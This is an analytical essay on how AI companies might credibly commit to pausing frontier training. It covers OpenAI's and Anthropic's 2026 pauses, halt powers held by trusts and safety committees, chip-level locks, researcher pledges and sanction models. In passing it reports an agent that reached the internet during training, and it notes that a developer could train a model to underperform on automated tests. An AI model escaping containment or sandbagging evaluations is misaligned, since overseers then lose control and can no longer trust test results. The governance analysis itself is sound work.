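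A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to run. This one depended on the model having no internet access, which made it a much clearer trigger than a capability test. Once the model had reached the internet, nobody needed to debate whether 45 or 55 was the fairer score.

OpenAI also said publicly what would end the pause. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then have people attack the system to look for other gaps. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The condition was specific and the company could meet it quickly. A promise to stay paused until models no longer cheat to score well would have been much harder to keep, because that condition is much harder to meet.

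### The announcements of 30 November

Anthropic next delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November until at least January. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. The company had decided that its next generation of models required better security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) than it had. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. The models it already sold were unaffected.

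Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. He proposed that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

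Anthropic's own wait is at most a quarter as long as the one it recommends for everybody. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that fears its rivals. A 90-day wait could use up most of its lead if it waited alone, but would change its position much less if everyone waited. Anthropic's written policy has the same gap between its own plans and its recommendations to the industry. There is also an argument for a short promise, since models of central banking suggest that a policymaker under strong temptation does better to make a modest promise and keep it.

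As a commitment device, the wait has a fixed length and forbids a specific use of the model. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and what counts as capability research. It could call a series of small improvements routine. Some work is also hard to classify. For instance, using a new model to fix faults in the code that trains all models might improve both safety and speed. Evaluators inside the company could at least watch how it makes these decisions.

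OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". According to Lotz, they want the limits to evolve and developers to share safety standards for increasingly powerful models. These proposals do not yet specify when OpenAI would stop.

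Altman had come closer to a rule early in November, when he told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training unless they can make an "extremely strong" case that humans will stay in control (EconoTimes, *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*, 2026). Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, so an ambiguous test result would be a reason to wait. But it would recreate the pressure Karnofsky described unless someone other than the developer judged the case.

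By then, the politics had changed from February, when Anthropic rewrote its promise. Amodei could cite a White House accord that supported steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and the heads of both companies were asking for limits. But unlike governments that suspended the gold standard in wartime, Anthropic had not promised to restore its old commitment. In November, Amodei still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

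### How much delay the waits would bring

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a computer model of how quickly AI could advance once it does much of the research itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used it to estimate how far each measure would push back two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model for superintelligence:

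| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Each new model starts helping with research late, which makes the next model late too. This delay builds up slowly because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, and only if all research stopped during each one. He compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85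 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

In his figures for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that the developer keeps it up throughout the period when AI is driving its own progress, though Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. All of his figures are medians with wide ranges.

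They also depend on a forecast of very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their forecast relies partly on METR's estimates that Anthropic is advancing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI contributes less to research than this, keeping a new model out of research for two weeks will delay progress by less than the table shows.

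Lifland, one of the forecasters, wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. But the estimates are not especially unfavourable to Anthropic, since he calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising it.

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The six weeks look more impressive than the 14-day wait, but Anthropic's researchers keep working during them, so the run that starts in January can use whatever they learn. Halting the research itself would delay progress far more and would be much harder for the company to accept.

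None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even a 60-day legal wait would add about four months, by Gould and Bostock's estimate, unless the agency used its power to extend the wait.

### A pause taken and a pause promised

| Pause in 2026 | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: some training | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
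| Anthropic, summer: training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next model | A decision to require a higher standard | At least six weeks |

These pauses are evidence that managers at both companies will sometimes stop. But a rival deciding whether to hold back in March needs to know what Anthropic will do in March, and a pause the previous August is little help in predicting that. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, made a similar complaint to Nolan, calling the summer pauses a good first step but asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

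In the example of the two probabilities, a company that pauses should raise people's estimate that it will stop when a promise requires it to. The pause should do less to raise their estimate that the promise will still be in place by then, which Anthropic's February rewrite lowered. A company could raise that second estimate only by leaving a promise unchanged when it became inconvenient, or by making it difficult to change.

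A pause also reveals less when the company had little choice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see. OpenAI could hardly have left a known hole in its network open, so its September pause is weak evidence of how it would respond to a more distant danger. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because by Amodei's account nothing had gone wrong.

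Both companies acknowledge that they lose ground by slowing down. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race, and says the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company stopped all work for six weeks while its rivals carried on at full speed, it would lose half of a three-month lead. But the work did not stop, and Lifland's estimate of two or three days suggests that Anthropic lost little of its research lead, although a later release could still mean six weeks of lost sales. Moving 100 researchers to safety may be the larger sacrifice if they stay there after January.

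OpenAI may have had another reason to tolerate a slowdown in September. Siddiqui reported that heavy use of its newest model had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Chips not used for training can often serve customers instead.

In every case the company chose when to stop and when to start again. OpenAI judged whether it had met its own condition for resuming in October. Amodei can extend Anthropic's delay in January, and the company could have ended it in December if a rival had released something alarming. It would have had to explain itself, having just said publicly that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model. That embarrassment is a real but mild penalty compared with losing a lead.

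Investors' reaction is hard to interpret. During the summer pauses, both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had no public share price to fall. But investors bought into its record offering in November, a few months after it had disclosed a pause of several weeks, and its shares rose on news of the next delay. They may have welcomed a company that seemed careful, or concluded that a few weeks would not affect its profits. They would be patient during a long halt only if the first explanation is correct.

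## Who holds the halt decision inside AI companies

In Rogoff's model, society delegates a tempting decision to someone who cares more about the danger than society does. An AI company would do the same if it gave such a person the power to stop a training run or a release and could not easily overrule or dismiss them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to this arrangement, because it can halt a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a company officer decide, and an independent trust chooses most of the directors who supervise them.

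### Anthropic's officer and board

At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the company's policy. The officer approves decisions to train or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of possible violations and decides what the policy means. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model, then inform the board and the trust. The policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, sets no term for the officer and does not protect the officer from dismissal.

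The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can object to the changes but has no vote on them.

The board and the trust have more power when a decision to go ahead with a model relies in major part on the argument that it adds little to the danger from rivals' models. Both must then approve the risk report, which is the closest anyone outside Anthropic's management comes to having the power to halt a model. But the policy does not state who judges whether the argument played a major role. Anthropic also publishes these reports only every three to six months, so a model could be in use before the trustees vote.

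In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A harsh review could embarrass the company into stopping, but it gives neither the reviewers nor the trust the power to order a halt.

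### The trust's hold on the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees. They hold no equity in Anthropic and do not share in its profits. In October 2026, the trustees were Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. Whatever his reasons for leaving, a trustee who hopes for a similar job has a reason to avoid quarrels with management.

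The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It can lose that majority through a vacancy, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) shows in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had split evenly over weakening the pause policy.

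Anthropic set out a new structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) when it offered shares to the public. The trust still elects most of the board, while a company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The board's safety and risk committee had two members in October, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Both hold seats that the trust fills.

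Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Two of the founders are the chief executive and the president, whom the board is supposed to supervise. McCallum's objection to independent central banks applies here, since some of the people a halt would restrain can help remove the restraint. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would need the employees' support, so whether the trust survived a dispute could depend on what employees thought of the halt.

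Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, checked Anthropic's prospectus for a rule on who decides whether to release a dangerous model. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board. The trust could respond to a reckless release by appointing new directors, who could then replace the chief executive. This threat is serious, but carrying it out would take time, and the model might already be on sale by then.

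### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group recommends safeguards. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the commercial company and can remove them.

OpenAI set out its safety committee's power in an agreement it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it restructured its business. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can require OpenAI to change its safety procedures or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring, announced similar terms. When the commercial company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only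 OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The committee's chair may attend the commercial board's meetings and must receive its safety information.

OpenAI therefore cannot abolish this halt power just by rewriting a policy. The attorneys general would have to accept new terms, or OpenAI would risk a dispute with them. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks OpenAI may ask for new terms if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. He told Gioino (2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

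The committee is less independent than its legal position suggests, because nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, worries that such directors will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano also attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

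A power to halt releases also does not clearly cover training runs or models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, and the September escape happened during training. If the committee blocked a release, OpenAI might still be able to use the model for its own research.

At Google DeepMind, the people who would halt a model are less independent of the people who would profit from it. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its safety framework relies on internal councils. Its founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

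Outsiders cannot easily tell how often any of these bodies has stopped or delayed a model, because companies do not have to publish much about how they govern themselves. The pauses of 2026 do not show what would happen if a committee or trust wanted to stop and the chief executive did not.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The non-profit's directors had the legal power to dismiss him and did not answer to investors. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Four days after the dismissal he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

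People still dispute the board's reasons. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, whereas Gioino writes that safety was reportedly part of it. The episode is therefore not a clean test of a safety halt, but it does show how quickly a formal power can collapse when the people a company depends on oppose its use. Posen argued that central banks stay independent when a strong constituency defends them, and OpenAI's directors had no such constituency. Employees could leave and investors could withhold money, while anyone who agreed with the board had little leverage.

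The directors also gave employees only a brief complaint about candour, which was not enough for hundreds of people to check whether the board was right. A decision based on a published test result that crosses a published threshold would be easier to defend.

A halt might also meet less resistance than the dismissal of a popular chief executive, because it leaves the leadership in place and the July petition shows that many employees want a way to slow development. But it is easier for employees to sign a petition for a rule that binds every company than to accept a halt at their own. Those who own shares would lose money if a rival took the company's customers.

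### "Who Can Say No?"

In October 2026, three members of the Rosenbacke family and the public health scholar Martin McKee proposed a test for halt powers like these. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask every developer who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer has to contain:

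- a named person who owns the decision, with the authority to make it;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used, or tested while independent observers watched, or else an honest admission that neither has happened.

The requirement for a tested stop is particularly useful because a company can write a halt power into its charter without giving anyone the passwords, staff or information needed to use it. To check, the Responsible Scaling Officer might halt a real training run without warning the engineers, while outsiders timed how long the computers took to stop. The drill would use some computing time, and it would not show whether executives would obey a halt order when a valuable release was at stake.

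Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score. Frequent stops may come from a vigilant supervisor or from poor checks earlier on. They think counting the decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative, because it includes cases where managers backed down before anyone had to stop them. This helps with the problem in Lohmann's model, where the absence of open conflict may mean that the delegate always gives way. A company could still inflate this count by proposing reckless plans and then withdrawing them.

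Anthropic's arrangements meet part of this test. Its policy has an effective date and assigns duties to the chief executive and an identifiable officer, but it does not require the company to publish how many decisions the officer or trust has changed. OpenAI's committee has a known chair, and its power dates from October 2025. But Rosenbacke and colleagues want one accountable person, because committee members can blame one another.

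Rosenbacke and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can give orders, and a bank cannot stop paying them after a disagreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay evaluators from a pool funded by all the companies. Evaluators could also halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

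Even a supervisor with real powers may hesitate to use them. Before Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023, the Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the most drastic one.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish their answers at first. Contracts would then give outsiders the power to order a halt, and laws would make the arrangement last. They examined fifty older mechanisms, from referees to bank supervision, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. This makes a small start look reasonable, but a list of well-known mechanisms probably omits small starts that led nowhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not show that their measures will work.

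### Compared with a central bank

| | Federal Reserve governors | Anthropic's trustees | OpenAI's safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The president, with the Senate's consent | The existing trustees | The foundation's board |
| How secure they are | Fourteen-year terms; the president needs cause to remove them | One-year terms | The foundation's board can replace them |
| What they decide | Interest rates, with the heads of regional banks | Who fills most of the board's seats | Whether to halt a release |
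| Where their information comes from | Their own economists and public statistics | Mainly the company's briefings and reports | Mainly the company |
| Who can overrule them | Congress, by passing a law | Founders and employees together | OpenAI, if the attorneys general accept new terms |
| Who loses money soon after interference | Lenders and savers | Few people | Few people |

As chair of the Federal Reserve, Bernanke was a delegate who voted on interest rates himself, but as a trustee he votes on who sits on the board that oversees the executives who decide whether to halt a model. The trust is therefore more like the president and Senate, who choose the Fed's governors, than like the governors themselves.

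It is also unclear whether the trustees are more cautious than the founders, as Rogoff's remedy requires. Anthropic chooses trustees for expertise in several fields, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A sensible generalist may well be a better trustee than a specialist who would halt everything. However, if the trustees weigh danger against progress much as the founders do, their independence protects against conflicts of interest but does little to offset the founders' temptation to continue.

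The trustees also lack a measurable goal like a central bank's. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and a trustee who thought a release violated it would have no equivalent of a monthly inflation figure to cite. The trustees depend on the company for most of the facts, but they can demand an outside review to get a second opinion on what managers tell them.

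OpenAI's committee has stronger decision-making powers and is harder to abolish than Anthropic's body of trustees, but the trustees have more control over who holds their seats because they elect their successors. A company could combine these strengths by giving the power to halt both training and release to a body whose members serve long terms and elect their successors, and by writing that power into an agreement with a state official.

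### If the delegate is too cautious

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, warn that strong delegates can defeat their own purpose. When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

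Fried regards OpenAI in 2023 as a second case. The directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats, he stayed, and several safety researchers later left. In both cases, the company removed or bypassed its delegates once they imposed a large enough loss. But two failures are little to generalise from, and neither concerned a decision to halt a dangerous model.

Before the share offering, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust, and Fried counts this in the company's favour. He expects trustees who know investors can remove them to back off before a dispute goes too far. But this power also weakens a pause promise, because a long halt is the kind of decision investors would resist.

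Suppose a company loses one unit of value for each month of a halt, and would lose four units through resignations, lawsuits and bad publicity if it replaced its safety committee. The company will accept a three-month halt but will replace the committee if it insists on six months. A committee that understands this will ask for less than four months, even if the missing safeguard needs six. The figures are invented, but a company could help a committee in this position in two ways. It can make the committee harder to replace, for instance by requiring an attorney general's consent. It can also reduce its losses from an intervention by letting the committee restrict a model to a few customers instead of stopping it.

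Lisa Cook kept her vote at the Federal Reserve while she fought her dismissal, and a company could also give its committee members time before a removal takes effect. Its rules could delay removing a member or abolishing the committee by six months, and specify that neither step would lift a halt already in force. In case the committee is too cautious, the rules could also end each halt after 90 days unless an outside body chosen by neither the company nor the committee agreed to extend it.

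## Devices designed for AI: hardware locks, conditional pledges and sanctions

A safety committee can order a halt, but employees still have to stop the computers, and they may refuse. Engineers have proposed AI chips that would enforce a halt themselves. Other proposals would have researchers stop work together, developers punish rivals that break a shared promise, and a leading country assure others that it will not use AI to dominate them. Each proposal adapts an older commitment device, and none has yet bound a frontier developer.

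### Chips that their owner cannot unlock

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, called a "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can monitor the chip's work and block anything that breaks a rule. In an arrangement called a binding commitment, the owner chooses the rules and a fixed term, and cannot remove the rules until the term ends.

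Suppose a developer promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations before 30 June. It loads the limit and the date into each chip's guarantee processor. The processor counts its own chip's operations, adds those of any chip whose results it has used, and blocks further work at the limit. The developer might split a large run into several small ones by feeding the output of one into the next as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest holding back unexplained data for three months. A model that needs ten times the limit would then take at least 30 months.

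Outsiders can check the commitment because each processor holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of the rules in force. A rival can verify the signature without seeing the developer's models or data. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors erase the key and can also destroy the chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. A seal that only revealed tampering would not be enough, because the owner could break it openly and start training.

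The arrangement resembles the locked savings accounts in the Philippines, which allowed early withdrawals in documented emergencies. A chip could have a similar way out if it accepted new rules signed by, say, three of five named organisations. Without one, the developer would be bound by a mistaken limit until the term ended.

The end of the term is dangerous. If two developers' commitments both expire on 30 June, each may spend June preparing a large run in case the other starts one on 1 July. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest renewing early. If both have agreed to renew by 31 March, a developer that does not renew gives its rival three months' warning, and its chips stay locked until 30 June. The central bank in Clayton and Schaab's model gives notice for a similar reason, but it needs a penalty to hold it to the old target.

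Starting is also difficult, because the developer that locks its chips first is at a disadvantage if the other does not follow. The developers could take turns locking a few chips at a time, much as Schelling's two donors could pay in instalments.

### What the hardware cannot yet do

Nobody has built the full system. One prototype measures a chip's power use, which gives clues about what the chip is doing but does not control it. The enclosure would have to keep tools out while releasing up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip. Chips also break down, and technicians who open an enclosure for repairs could tamper with it. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. Software that checks compliance with complex rules without exposing trade secrets also needs much more research.

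They estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to build the locks into their leading products. Older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding locks to existing chips might take two to four years if it went smoothly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. If AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect, built-in locks will come too late for the first halts.

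The choice of trigger is another weakness, because a chip can count operations but cannot detect whether a model is dangerous. It could require automated tests during training, but a developer might train the model to do badly on them. The original idea was for chips to enforce a complete set of rules without outside inspection. Petrie and colleagues judged this infeasible for early versions, partly because nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough. A limit on computing power is much clearer, but it becomes a worse measure of danger as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing power.

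The locks also bind only the chips they are installed on, so a developer could lock everything in its own data centres and train the forbidden model on rented chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that controls on known chips would keep working as dangerous models came to need less computing power, but that inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden chips. They cite the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but matched only 15% of them to specific buildings. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 powerful chips, but may miss smaller ones.

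Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government could find more. A company's hidden chips would probably be easier to find than a country's, because auditors could examine the company's cloud and electricity bills. A country that makes its own chips can also leave an agreement gradually by making new chips without locks.

Petrie and colleagues nevertheless think an agreement between countries could last. In their simple model, the agreement is stable if a country that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, a race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is at most about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. If the existing balance is worth 1 and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, a country that cheats at those limits can expect 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 1, the same as if it stayed in the agreement.

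### Researchers who stop only together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a pledge for individual researchers that would need no new hardware. Each would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company signed too. The post leaves both numbers open and lists seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Signatories could take unpaid leave, or come to work but refuse to work on anything except safety.

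The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to stop working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. They had pioneered the research but could not rule out a catastrophe.

Organisers would first survey employees on whether they would accept any version of the pledge and what might stop them from signing. They would then set up a website that kept signatories' names secret until the threshold was met. Until then, it would publish only a tally for each unnamed company. The author had not run the survey and could not lead the project, but offered the idea to anyone willing to take it up.

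The pledge resembles the conditional promise in the pause game, but employees make it instead of companies. It could help people who are afraid to act alone, since a researcher who walks out alone may lose a job and change nothing. But because every company must reach the threshold, the most reluctant one can block the pledge. If N is 50, and six companies have 200 signatories each while the seventh has 49, nobody has to stop. Lowering N to 10 would make the pledge easier to trigger, but losing ten people would barely slow a large company.

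Signing is risky too. The website would have to confirm where people worked without alerting their employers, and the author knows of no risk-free way to check a work email address. Employers could dismiss people who walked out, and foreign staff on US H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face trouble with their government, but if the pledge left out Chinese companies, some Americans might refuse to sign.

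Even if enough people signed, the pledge could fail when they had to walk out. Smokers in the Philippines who broke their contract lost a deposit, whereas a researcher who stayed at work would keep a salary and lose only the respect of some colleagues. A fund to replace lost wages would make the pledge easier to keep.

A walkout may also matter less as AI takes over more of the research. One reader of the post suggested that progress might depend more on computing resources than on researchers, and the author agreed that their chance to make a major difference might be running out.

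The employees' petition of July 2026 did not oblige anyone to stop work. Fortune (2026) quotes its statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Some signatories were blunter, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, whom Axios quotes as writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The survey could have measured how many signatories would give up several months' pay to slow the race.

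### Promises that rivals can punish

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers may promise to work safely and face punishment only if they break that promise. Two developers compete to finish 100 steps of work and win a large prize. A safe developer pays a small cost and moves at speed 1. In the main example, an unsafe one moves at speed 1.5 but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

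If the chance of disaster is 60%, their formulas give each developer roughly these average gains per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 1 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Both developers would rather be safe together than unsafe together, but each gains by skipping safety precautions. This tends to make unsafe work spread when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers choose safety without any promise.

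The model has five strategies:

- promise, keep the promise, and punish a partner who cheats;
- promise and keep the promise, but never punish;
- promise and cheat;
- refuse to promise and work unsafely;
- refuse to promise but work safely anyway.

Developers who promise sincerely work safely only if their rival has promised too. A company that refuses therefore cannot take advantage of their caution.

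Promises help most in the lower part of the 33% to 78% range, provided punishing a cheat slows the punisher only a little. In one example, an honest developer punishes a cheat, cutting the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and its own from 1 to 0.7, so the honest developer takes the lead. If punishing cuts the honest developer's speed by 1 instead, that developer stops, and some cheats survive. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

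In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. When the chance of disaster is below 33%, they treat fast, unsafe work as better for everyone, and so prefer voluntary promises to a rule that punishes all unsafe work. If the model included harm to outsiders, a one-in-three chance of catastrophe would be plainly unacceptable, and the case for letting companies opt out would mostly disappear.

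The scheme resembles the smokers' deposit contract, since people choose whether to sign and only those who sign can be penalised. It works only if someone notices a breach by the next round and can slow the cheat down. A modest fine would not slow a rich developer, though cutting off its chips would. Rivals that agreed to impose such penalties together might break competition law, and Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even beneficial cooperation. Han and colleagues tested the scheme only in a mathematical model.

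### Assurances from a country that is ahead

A country with a large lead in AI may also need others to believe that it will hold back. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine the United States developing AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. A rival government that feared this might attack first, so the United States would benefit from a credible promise not to exploit its lead.

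Suppose a war would cost the United States 10. An aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals, and a restrained one would gain nothing. If the government can prevent the war by spending money on reassurance, a restrained government will pay up to 10, while an aggressive one will pay up to 110, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate its rivals later. Rivals therefore cannot tell the two apart by what they spend.

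Tying hands works better in principle, because the government is penalized only if it breaks its promise. But the penalty would have to be at least 100. Voters might not punish a president for a broken promise that made the country stronger, and other countries might no longer be able to impose a penalty. The government's intentions could also change, either after an election or because domination had become achievable. A developer's bond has the same weakness, since a billion dollars would be a small loss to a company that expected to dominate the world economy with its next model.

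Patell and Guest suggest giving a third party something more valuable to hold in escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This resembles a smoker's deposit, except that the depositor might be strong enough to take it back by force. To do that, the United States would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

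Another proposal would automatically shut down key assets, such as military data centres, after an American first strike. This would need a reliable way to detect a first strike, since a rival might fake one. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a partly automatic penalty. If a party complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not block the penalty. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

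Nobody has tried escrow or automatic shutdown for this purpose. Patell and Guest recommend starting with more ordinary steps, such as closer congressional oversight of the use of force. These may be enough if rivals are unsure whether the United States could or would dominate them, because an assurance then only has to make war look like the worse option.

The most ambitious proposal is to build the promise into the AI, so that it refuses to help attack other countries. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. AI systems also help build their successors, so even a perfect refusal might last only one generation unless each model also refused to help build a successor without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that such a requirement could make a bad principle as permanent as a good one, and would deliberately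 weaken people's ability to correct a model's goals.

A developer could train its best model to refuse any work on a more powerful one. Such a guarantee resembles a constitutional clause that nobody may amend, which a country can still escape by replacing the whole constitution, as Bolivia did in 1831. The developer's engineers could likewise go back to a copy of the model saved before that training and use it to build the successor.
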